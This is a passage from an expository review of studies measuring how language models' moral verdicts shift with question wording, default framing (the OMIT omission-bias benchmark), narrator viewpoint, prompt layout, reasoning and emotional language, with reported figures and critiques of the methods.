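Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, varying which letter meant yes and which came first. This isolates a preference for the affirmative verdict regardless of its label, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, appeared nearly unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but had a verdict attachment of 0.42. In a yes-or-no question, the affirmative verdict is always labeled "yes", so opposite biases toward the verdict and the word can offset each other.

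The 0.42 depends heavily on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.42 is therefore better treated as a warning about approve-or-oppose questions than as a stable trait of the model. The wider finding of bias is more robust. Of 276 bias estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After a Holm correction, and ignoring effects of 0.05 or less, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed some bias.

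Huang also tested models with reasoning, which often reduced the bias. A thinking budget of 8,000 tokens changed Sonnet 4.5's bias from −0.91 to −0.22. For a model with no overall leaning on the dilemmas, that change would raise the share of "yes, I approve" answers from about 5% to 39% without any change in its moral views. A tester who asked only whether the model approved might report that thinking had made it much more utilitarian.

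Other models responded differently. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from none to high left its yes-or-no score almost unchanged, at −0.09, while verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's score went from 0.01 with no reasoning to 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high. The bias changes with reasoning, so a fair comparison needs balanced questions both with and without it.

Another solution is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Huang tried this on 23,035 answers to questions with two possible courses of action. Judge models from two different families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both classified. Finer verdicts are harder to classify. When two people sorted free-form replies into van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five categories of blame, they agreed on only 66% of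 them.

### Easy dilemmas, familiar dilemmas and missing answers

A small effect can mean that a model is robust to wording, or only that it already leaned strongly one way on the dilemmas tested. Huang models the probability of choosing the option with the better consequences as σ((θ ± *m*) ÷ *s*). Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, measured from separate ratings, *m* is the push from the wording, and *s* is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. The function σ converts the result into a probability. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2 and the model has no leaning (θ = 0), the two wordings produce that choice 73% and 27% of the time. If the model leans strongly toward that option (θ = 0.8), they produce it 99% and 95% of the time. The push is the same in both cases, but a test made up only of dilemmas like the second would show a small effect.

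This happened with Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little bias overall but was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. In Huang's model, Gemini's low bias score comes from two large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17, so its low score is much better evidence of robustness.

Reasoning can make this ceiling effect worse. In two open-weight models that Huang also tested, thinking roughly halved *s*, making the models more decisive. If most of the dilemmas are already clear-cut for a model, this greater decisiveness alone would lower its flip rates for both relevant and irrelevant edits, as in outcome B. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results, the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% where a model's repeated verdicts were nearly unanimous and 35% to 55% where they were mixed. Testers therefore need plenty of dilemmas on which the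 model's direct verdicts are divided, and should choose them using separate runs to avoid picking ones where the verdicts were divided only by chance.

Famous dilemmas pose a different problem, because a model trained on the trolley problem may repeat the most common verdict in its training data even when the numbers have been changed. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning doesn't necessarily remove this problem, since reasoning might make the model more likely to take the change into account or more likely to reproduce the textbook discussion. Huang took most of the 20 dilemmas word for word from published material and acknowledges that the models may have been trained on them.

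To test whether the biases carried over, Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's results to predict its biases on ten further dilemmas, five of them newly written. The predicted pull of the word was −0.44 and the measured pull was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. This suggests that the response biases didn't depend on those particular stories, though the verdicts might have. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced the risk that models had seen the material in training by using Reddit posts from early 2025, but posts that were new to the models they tested may be in the training data of later ones. The safest check is to write new dilemmas with the same structure as the classics and see whether selectivity is similar on both.

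Missing answers can also create a difference between modes. Huang's software could parse only 81% of Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no answers with thinking off, compared with 95% with an 8,000-token budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it parsed every answer with thinking off but only 65% at maximum effort, mainly because the model had bolded its answer and added a full stop. Unparsed answers were more common on dilemmas where the model had no strong leaning, so discarding them would have removed many of the cases most likely to flip. A more lenient parser recovered nearly all the missing answers.

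Real refusals are harder to fix because there is no verdict to recover. Testers should report refusals and unreadable answers separately for each mode, then compare the modes on dilemmas that the model answered in both. They can also estimate how much the missing answers could change the result by counting every missing pair first as a flip and then as no flip. If 8% of pairs are missing in one mode, its flip rate is uncertain by up to eight points, more than the five-point change the test was designed to detect.

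## Testing action and omission framing

A driver hits a deer on a forest road and leaves it badly injured and in pain. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will intervene. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

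*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a test for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by failing to act. People have this bias, and Lee and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which Ritov and Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate. A model with the same bias might advise a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling it in the first place, even though the medical facts are identical.

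The perturbation changes the default, meaning what happens if the person in the story does nothing. The friend waits in the action frame, but in the omission frame the friend will go ahead unless the driver intervenes. Each frame gets a yes-or-no answer, so there are four possible pairs of answers.

| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer | Type of pair |
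|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lives on in pain, then dies in the other frame | Double inaction |
| Yes | Yes | Dies, then lives on in pain in the other frame | Double action |
| Yes | No | Dies in both frames | Frame-consistent |
| No | Yes | Lives on in pain in both frames | Frame-consistent |

Dividing the number of pairs of each type by the total gives three rates that add up to one. Lee and colleagues use "omission bias" for double inaction and "action bias" for double action. A consistent model has to switch between "yes" and "no" when the frame changes, so an ordinary flip rate on those words would count its consistency as instability. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would score 0.25 for double inaction, 0.25 for double action and 0.50 for frame-consistency.

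Double inaction isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks ordering a killing is worse than letting one happen could answer no to both questions on principle, and for that person the default is morally relevant. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better. Double action is harder to defend, since few principles would require the driver both to order the killing and to prevent it.

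Omission bias also differs from status quo bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as a preference for the current state of affairs. A driver who wanted the deer to stay as it is would refuse to have it killed and would also stop the friend, and these choices are consistent. The two biases are harder to separate if the status quo includes the friend's plan, because preserving the status quo then means doing nothing.

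### Omission bias in models and people

The main evidence that models show this bias more strongly than people comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In the first of its four studies, 285 people in the US and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

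404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A tester who asked only questions where the altruistic option was to do nothing would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

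The bias appeared again in a second study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the bias's origin by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed omission bias, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. The researchers therefore suspect that chatbot training introduces or amplifies the bias, though a comparison within one model family can't show that this happens in other families.

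None of the four models in the main comparison was a reasoning model, and Lee and colleagues point out that they did not test any way of reducing the bias. The study gives good reason to think that chatbots of that generation leaned towards inaction, but it does not show how step-by-step reasoning would affect that bias.

### The OMIT benchmark

Lee and colleagues built OMIT, a set of 218 paired scenarios, partly to answer that question. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a pair with the same people and the same two possible outcomes. They told it not to make the person about to act a boss or other authority figure, because a model might decline to stop that person out of deference.

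This left 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one role favoured an outcome in both frames and another role favoured the opposite outcome in both frames. Moral theories plausibly conflict on the 218 remaining pairs.

The chosen pairs also bring out the bias more than the others do. When eight models answered directly, their average double-inaction rate was 0.30 on the chosen pairs, compared with 0.17 on a random sample of all usable pairs and 0.12 on a sample of the rejected ones. The rates below therefore describe hard dilemmas and would be lower on a broader mix. No people answered the pairs, so the results can't show whether the models did worse than a person would.

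With direct answers, double inaction ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma-3-12B. In each model family that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. In Llama 3.1, for instance, it fell from 0.491 at 8 billion parameters to 0.110 at 70 billion. Gemini's low rate overstates its consistency, because it also had the highest double-action rate of the eight models, at 0.227. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B were frame-consistent on less than 50% of the pairs, which is below the rate expected from random answers.

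### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Lee and colleagues then gave the same models four prompts that asked for written reasoning, presenting each frame in a separate call. The table shows the average rates for the eight models.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Double inaction | Double action | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer yes or no, with no reasons | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
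| Step by step | Reason freely, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Consider the opposite | Give a tentative answer, make the best case against it in one sentence, then answer | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the reverse | Give a tentative answer, judge the story with the default reversed, then answer the original question | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |
| Principle first | State a general moral position in one sentence, then apply it to the question | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |

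Step-by-step reasoning lowered double inaction in all eight models and cut the average by more than half. But frame-consistency rose by only 0.080, half as much as double inaction fell. A rise in double action accounted for the other half, so on average a bias toward action replaced part of the bias toward inaction.

Lee and colleagues traced 517 pairs that had shown double inaction with direct answers. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 were consistent, 174 were unchanged and 73 showed double action, so about four in five of the pairs that changed became consistent. But the total number of consistent pairs across the eight models rose by only about 140, so more than 100 previously consistent pairs must have become inconsistent. Some of those would probably have changed if the models had answered directly again, but part of the new double action came from pairs that had been consistent with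 direct answers.

The averages also suggest that leaning towards inaction is distinct from being inconsistent. Step-by-step reasoning removed almost all of the average lean, but the share of inconsistent pairs only fell from 36% to 28%. With direct answers, double inaction was nearly five times as common as double action. With step-by-step reasoning, the two were equally common, as they would be if a model with no lean made random errors.

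Random slips don't explain every model's results, however. Gemma-3-27B's double inaction fell from 0.298 to 0.037 while its double action rose from 0.046 to 0.234, a shift towards acting, or at least towards saying yes.

The next table gives the frame-consistent rate for each model, which is the best single measure of whether a prompt helped.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Consider the opposite | Imagine the reverse | Principle first |
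|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.307 | 0.743 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.440 | 0.670 | 0.188 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.592 | 0.450 | 0.766 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.405 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.844 | 0.748 | 0.784 | 0.633 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.642 | 0.758 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.780 |
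| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.821 | 0.848 | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.894 |

Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent model when it answered directly, and the only one that step-by-step reasoning made less consistent. Its double-inaction pairs fell from 24 to 19, which would have counted as an improvement in a test that reported only those pairs. But its double-action pairs rose from 10 to 36, for a net loss of 21 consistent pairs out of 218. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Only 34 pairs were inconsistent under direct answering, so at most 34 could have improved while 55 got worse, and even that split has a p-value of about 0.03. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, however, because Llama-3.1-70B was singled out as the worst of eight results.

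Lee and colleagues' example of reasoning working well comes from the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. In the example, a doctor discovers that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When the model answered directly, it chose not to report the colleague, but it also chose not to withdraw a report that was ready to be submitted. After reasoning step by step, it still declined to report but chose to withdraw the report, and both times it gave most weight to the patients who needed the medicine. The guidance hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which one consideration leads to the same outcome whether or not a report is the default, but the pattern was not typical of how reasoning affected this model.

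### Why a tentative answer might make things worse

Both prompts that asked for a tentative answer increased average double inaction. Asking models to imagine the reverse raised it in every model, most of all in Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 0.063 to 0.683. Asking them to consider the opposite raised it in six models and lowered it slightly in GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Only GPT-4o-mini became more consistent.

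Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to answer no when it is uncertain, and that its later reasoning may rationalise that answer. When a model reasons freely or states a principle first, it can evaluate the outcome before answering. If it concludes that the deer's suffering should end, it can answer yes to having the deer killed and no to stopping the friend.

The order of the steps fits this explanation, but rationalisation alone would not produce these results. If the tentative answer were the same as a direct answer, and the model then merely defended it, double inaction would stay at 0.300, but it rose to 0.404 and 0.567. Either the tentative answers were already "no" more often than the direct ones, or the later steps made models more likely to answer "no".

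The second possibility is plausible for the prompt that asks for the opposite case. A model that has tentatively chosen to act must write the strongest argument against acting, and may then change its answer. A cautious model may be less likely to change its answer after writing the strongest argument against doing nothing. Because the prompt asks for each tentative answer in writing, researchers could check this by comparing the direct, tentative and final answers on every pair.

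Prompt complexity doesn't explain the results well either. The principle-first prompt also had labelled stages, and the statement of principle could not include "yes", "no" or any specific action verb from the question. The prompt still reduced double inaction in six of the eight models.

Another possibility is that models answered the wrong version of the question, especially after considering the reverse. Suppose a model favors the deer's death, so its correct answers are yes in the action frame and no in the omission frame. Answering the reversed question only in the action frame would produce two noes, and doing so only in the omission frame would produce two yeses. These errors should therefore have increased both biases, but double action fell from 0.062 to 0.013. Random guessing would also have increased double action. Confusion between the versions could explain the result only if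 it tends to make models answer no.

That may be what happened to Llama-3.1-8B. Under the principle-first prompt, its double inaction rose from 0.491 to 0.896, and about 95% of its answers were no. When the prompt asked it to imagine the reverse, about 98% were no. A small model may struggle to apply an abstract principle correctly to a particular question.

The answer format could also have contributed. Both of these prompts specified "Answer 1: yes|no", while the other three listed "ANSWER: yes" and "ANSWER: no" as separate alternatives. If a small model handled the compressed format badly, formatting errors would account for part of its apparent preference for inaction.

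Whatever the cause, including Llama-3.1-8B changes the ranking of the prompts. Without it, average frame-consistency is 0.66 for direct answers, 0.74 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.76 for stating a principle first. Stating a principle helped most of the remaining models at least as much as step-by-step reasoning did, but it worked poorly for Llama-3.1-8B, which couldn't carry out the instruction.

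There is less support for the idea that principles make the answers consistent. Lee and colleagues searched the step-by-step reasoning for language about moral principles, duties or named ethical theories. Among the pairs that began as double inaction, they found it in 60.7% of those that became consistent, 61.6% of those that became double action and 44.8% of those that stayed the same. Such language was more common when the answers changed, but it was about as common in pairs that became inconsistent in the opposite direction as in pairs that became consistent.

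A cleaner experiment would add a request for a tentative yes or no at the start of the response to both the step-by-step and principle-first prompts, and change nothing else. If double inaction rose in both cases, early commitment would be the likely cause. The existing prompts don't isolate this effect because the two that ask for a tentative answer also ask for an opposing argument or an imagined reversal. The results are already a good reason to avoid prompts of that kind when testing how reasoning affects moral verdicts.

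### Thinking mode and current models

These experiments elicited reasoning only through prompts, and most of the eight models were small or well over a year old by late 2026. Lee and colleagues tested five more models, but only with direct answers. The rate of double inaction was 0.252 for GLM-4.6, 0.220 for DeepSeek Chat, 0.179 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.119 for Grok 4.3 and 0.060 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o showed double action more often than double inaction. GPT-4o was prone to inaction in the study by Cheung and colleagues, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the dilemmas, the question format or the version of the model.

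*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl) compared o1-mini with GPT-4o using only one frame. Even setting aside GPT-4o's refusals, the comparison is hard to interpret because saying yes to pulling the trolley lever means both acting and saving more lives. A model could say yes more often because it gives more weight to the number of deaths or because it has a weaker bias against acting. Asking whether to stop someone else from pulling the lever would have helped to separate these explanations.

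Huang ran the closest test on current reasoning models, using dilemmas partly taken from Cheung and colleagues. Huang found smaller biases with reasoning, but changed only the question and kept every story the same. The biases therefore concern the wording of the answer, and we can't infer from them whether reasoning weakens a preference for leaving the default in place.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* covers both defaults and reasoning models, though its task has no moral content. Models played a game in which they spent points to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the experimenters sometimes set one option as the default, suggested it or highlighted it. These nudges influenced models far more than people. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't reliably steady the models' choices. Recent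 reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with considerable computation. These results give reason to doubt that thinking mode will reliably remove the influence of defaults from moral verdicts, though a points game is very different from a moral test.

A better test would run OMIT's pairs on one model with thinking off and on. It would also need to account for bias towards particular answer words, since "no" means inaction in both frames. On OMIT, Claude Sonnet 4.5's direct answers showed double inaction on about 39 pairs and double action on one. Either a preference for inaction or the bias towards "no" that Huang measured in this model could produce this pattern. Thinking weakens that bias, so it could sharply reduce double inaction without changing how the model weighs acting against not acting.

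Two more questions about the deer would distinguish a bias towards the word "no" from a preference for inaction. When the friend is waiting, the tester can also ask whether the driver will leave the friend waiting. When the friend is about to act, the tester can also ask whether the driver will let the friend go ahead. In both new questions, "yes" means inaction. A model biased towards "no" will answer no to all four questions, while a model that prefers inaction will answer no to the original two and yes to the new ones.

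## Testing viewpoint, prompt layout and emotional language

The paired questions about the deer differed in what happens if nobody acts. Other experiments keep the events in a story the same and change only how the narrator tells them or how the prompt asks for a verdict.

In one Reddit post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave to four models, a man was making tea when his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked for an Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her away from it, and she felt judged. His post ends by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three models said that nobody was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend and not him. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

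The models had to judge how the man treated his girlfriend, and he treated her the same way in both versions, though a reader might think slightly worse of him for being so sure of himself.

The full test used 2,939 such conflicts and four models that gave verdicts without reasoning first: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 edited versions of each post.

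| Kind of edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding a sentence about unusually warm weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | Retelling the story about "the main person" | 24.3% |

Many of these changes were substantial. Across all the edits, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

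The persuasion edits are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. If most of the narrator's friends think he overreacted, for example, that is some evidence that he did. Adding a sentence reporting the friends' view raised blame by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of the six persuasion edits. Adding a claim of innocence also raised blame, by 1.9 points, so the tea case moved in the typical direction, though by a far from typical amount.

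### Viewpoint or answer labels

The 24.3% figure combines the results of two rewrites. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Removing the references to Reddit changed 21.3%, even though this version kept the first person of the original posts.

Something besides viewpoint must therefore explain much of the effect, and the answer labels are a likely cause. For the original posts, models had to decide whether the writer was "the asshole" and answer with the forum's own abbreviations. For the rewritten posts, they chose from labels such as "At_Fault". A model could easily judge the man with the tea a little at fault but not an asshole. Gemini also reworked the whole post for these versions, whereas a surface edit changed a single sentence or detail. Only the six-point gap between the two rewrites bears directly on Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that models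 treat narrative perspective as morally informative.

A newer study, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), avoids the problem with labels. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues gave models first-person and third-person versions of Reddit posts, let them answer freely, and had another model judge which answer put more fault on the narrator. A score of 0.5 means that first-person telling neither helped nor hurt the narrator overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means first-person telling helped the narrator in about 12 more cases per 100 posts than it hurt.

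Those scores show that the three frontier models don't systematically side with the narrator. Viewpoint could still affect their decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the scores. *ABHBench* (2026), which casts the model as an android deciding whether to shoot, found that switching from first to third person changed decisions, in a direction that depended on the model.

Reasoning could probably make verdicts more consistent across viewpoint edits than across the paraphrase pairs in Madur's study, since models already gave matching verdicts on those pairs. A test of this would have to keep the answer labels the same in every version.

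### Explaining before judging

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation, and an alternative prompt reversed the order. With the alternative prompt, the model writes an analysis before it chooses a verdict, so comparing the two is a small test of reasoning before commitment. This test has some advantages over a typical chain-of-thought prompt, because the model writes about the same amount either way and nothing in the prompt hints that the stakes are high. However, the paragraph's purpose also differs, since the model uses it to analyse the situation rather than to defend a verdict it has already given.

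On 100 unedited posts, changing the order changed 22.8% of verdicts. The noise floor in the full set of posts was about 8%, which overstates the noise because it counts any disagreement among three runs. But the true floor for these 100 posts could be higher than 8%, because the researchers chose them so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were spread evenly over four categories. That gave extra weight to posts where everyone or no one was at fault, and verdicts on those posts were the least stable. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain most of the effect in GPT-4.1, where the order changed 21% of verdicts and the floor was 3.9%.

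Explaining first also made the models less likely to blame one party alone. Across a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the share of such verdicts fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, while the share that blamed everyone or no one rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. These figures omit more than a tenth of the verdicts in each layout, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

This is evidence against the strictest version of the elaboration hypothesis. If the model always settled on a verdict before writing anything, it shouldn't matter whether the explanation came before or after the verdict.

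However, a third layout had almost the same effect without adding any reasoning, changing 22.5% of verdicts. It still asked for the verdict first, but put the instructions in the system message, a separate part of the prompt that normally holds standing instructions.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
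| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |

Explaining first had the larger effect in three of the four models, but each percentage comes from only 100 posts. Some of the 22.8% may come from the unfamiliar prompt and have little to do with what the model wrote in its paragraph.

Even if the paragraph caused all these changes, they might not be improvements. In the tea case, a model that starts by describing both the man's worry and the woman's right to choose may well conclude that neither is at fault. That could be a fairer verdict, or the model could be avoiding a judgment it ought to make. The study has no agreed right answer to settle which it is.

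Testing whether explaining first improves models' verdicts would require an edit that ought to change the verdict. For example, if the girlfriend had asked the man the day before to talk her out of caffeine if she ever wanted some, most people would blame him less. If models that explained first responded more reliably to that fact, and less to his closing sentence, that would be good evidence that the explanation helped. The 1,200 posts can't provide this evidence because none of the edits was designed to reverse the right verdict.

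Committing to a verdict early may also protect it from instructions about tone. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, meaning more willing to acknowledge the user's perspective, its judgments moved towards the narrator, and its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote their answer first and then revised its tone, Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50.

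Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models the post without any instructions. Verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies to unedited posts offered advice but no verdict. This layout appeared to change 55% of verdicts, but that figure is probably too high because GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the free-form replies into the five categories, agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of the replies they checked. It agreed with them much more often on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame.

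### Reasoning models and prompt layout

The researchers then tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on the 1,200 posts. If reasoning lets a model work through the conflict itself, the layout of the prompt should matter less. The researchers reported overall flip rates of 17.2% for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude, 18.7% for R1 and 22.9% for QwQ. They compared the average of 19.4% with the 12.4% average for story edits in the ordinary models.

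That contrast makes reasoning look worse than it should, because the 12.4% comes from the full set of posts, while the 1,200 include a much higher share of borderline cases. The flip rates also don't match the appendix's figures for disagreement between layouts. For instance, R1 gave different verdicts in 27% of its comparisons between two layouts, well above its overall flip rate of 18.7%.

A more useful comparison in the appendix pairs each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company and gives the share of posts on which each model's verdict was the same in all three structured layouts.

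| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Same verdict in all three layouts, ordinary → reasoning | Difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% → 69.2% | +1.4 points | Same model, with thinking switched on |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% → 61.3% | +2.7 points | Further training on a shared base |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% → 64.0% | +4.4 points | Size and training |
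| o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% → 78.4% | +19.5 points | Different models |

The 19.5-point difference between o3-mini and GPT-4.1 is the least informative. The system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, an unusually high share, so almost any other model would have seemed less sensitive by comparison.

V3 and R1 are the closest match among the pairs of separate models, but R1's advantage is small, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to +7 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. R1 gave no usable answer to 9.5% of the explanation-first prompts but only 0.3% of the verdict-first ones, and the appendix compares its layouts on 1,074 of the 1,200 posts. R1's agreement would be about 55%, lower than V3's, if it had been inconsistent on all the missing posts, and about 65% if it had been consistent on all of them.

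The only same-model comparison is for Claude, and the change there is even smaller. A similar calculation gives an interval of about −2 to +5 points. Reasoning may have made these models slightly steadier across layouts, but the results are also compatible with no effect.

A breakdown by layout would be more informative than the three-way agreement, which combines the effect of asking for the verdict before or after the explanation with the effect of moving the instructions into the system message. A reasoning model writes its trace before the verdict even when the prompt asks for the verdict first. If ordinary models change their verdicts because explaining first gives them a chance to reason, reasoning models should respond much less to the change of order. They could still respond just as much to moving the instructions.

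Sensitivity to layout is also separate from sensitivity to the story. Moving an instruction gives the model no new information about the man, his girlfriend or the tea, so it shouldn't change the verdict under any moral principle, whereas a change to the story might justify a different verdict. A model could give the same verdict in every layout and still ignore the fact that the girlfriend had asked for help avoiding caffeine. Another could take that fact into account in every layout but judge borderline cases differently depending on where the instructions were.

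The evidence on story changes is weaker. Surface edits changed 26.9% of QwQ's verdicts and between 12.9% and 21.2% of the other reasoning models' verdicts. These rates are well above the 7.5% for ordinary models, but they again come from the sample with more borderline posts. A fair comparison would require testing the ordinary models on the same 1,200 posts.

### Self-checking and unstable verdicts

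Three of the reasoning models provided a total of 9,831 traces, which the researchers searched for self-checking using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-checking included testing a conclusion against the facts, reconsidering a first impression, and making the case for the other side. A model's verdicts agreed across the three layouts 37.9% of the time when it checked itself in all of them, compared with 76.2% when it checked itself in none.

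Difficult cases could explain why self-checking is associated with less stable verdicts, even if self-checking doesn't cause the instability. When both sides have a point, a model has more reason to reconsider, and its verdict is more likely to vary whether or not it does.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. Verdicts agree across layouts in 80% of the easy cases and 33% of the hard ones, whether or not the model checks itself. The model checks itself in 10% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones. Agreement would then be 37.7% in the cases with checking and 75.3% in the cases without it. These figures nearly match the real ones, even though checking has no effect in the example.

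The study offers some support for this explanation. Models agreed with one another 24.6% of the time on posts with a lot of self-checking, compared with 81.7% on posts with little. When one model checked itself on a post, the others did too 85.2% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that the post prompts the checking.

The last figure, 85.2%, is hard to interpret because the main text reports self-checking in 45.8% of traces and the appendix reports it in 85.6%. If the lower rate is right, the models strongly tended to check themselves on the same posts, but if the higher rate is right, 85.2% is about what chance would produce. The discrepancy may come from how strictly Gemini applied the definition of self-checking. It also makes the link between self-checking and instability less certain.

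The quality of the checking also varied. The appendix counts a check as strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict. Half of Claude's traces contained strong checking, compared with 21.5% of R1's and 14.0% of QwQ's. QwQ often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling anything. Claude was also the steadiest across layouts, which fits the idea that strong checking helps. But QwQ was slightly steadier than R1 despite its weaker checking, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

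Comparing cases of similar difficulty would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could measure difficulty by how often an ordinary model changes its verdict when it gets the same prompt again. They could also choose a random half of the cases and tell a model to check its conclusion on those. If its verdicts were less stable on that half, the instruction to check would be the cause.

### Emotional language and fixed rules

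Emotional words can shift moral ratings even when the action stays the same. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short descriptions of everyday conduct. For example, someone bought a puppy from a breeder with joy in one version and with remorse in another. Seven models rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24.

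A second test used pairs of claims that differed in a morally relevant way. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to both claims made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claim above the reasonable one in up to 20% of cases, compared with 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. This compares different models, so it can't show whether reasoning made the stronger ones more resistant.

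Some emotions may also deserve weight, so it would be a mistake to treat every response to emotion as an error. Remorse tended to raise acceptability despite being a negative emotion, and people often judge a remorseful person less harshly. When four people rated 100 of the situations, negative emotions raised their ratings slightly, by 0.25 points on average.

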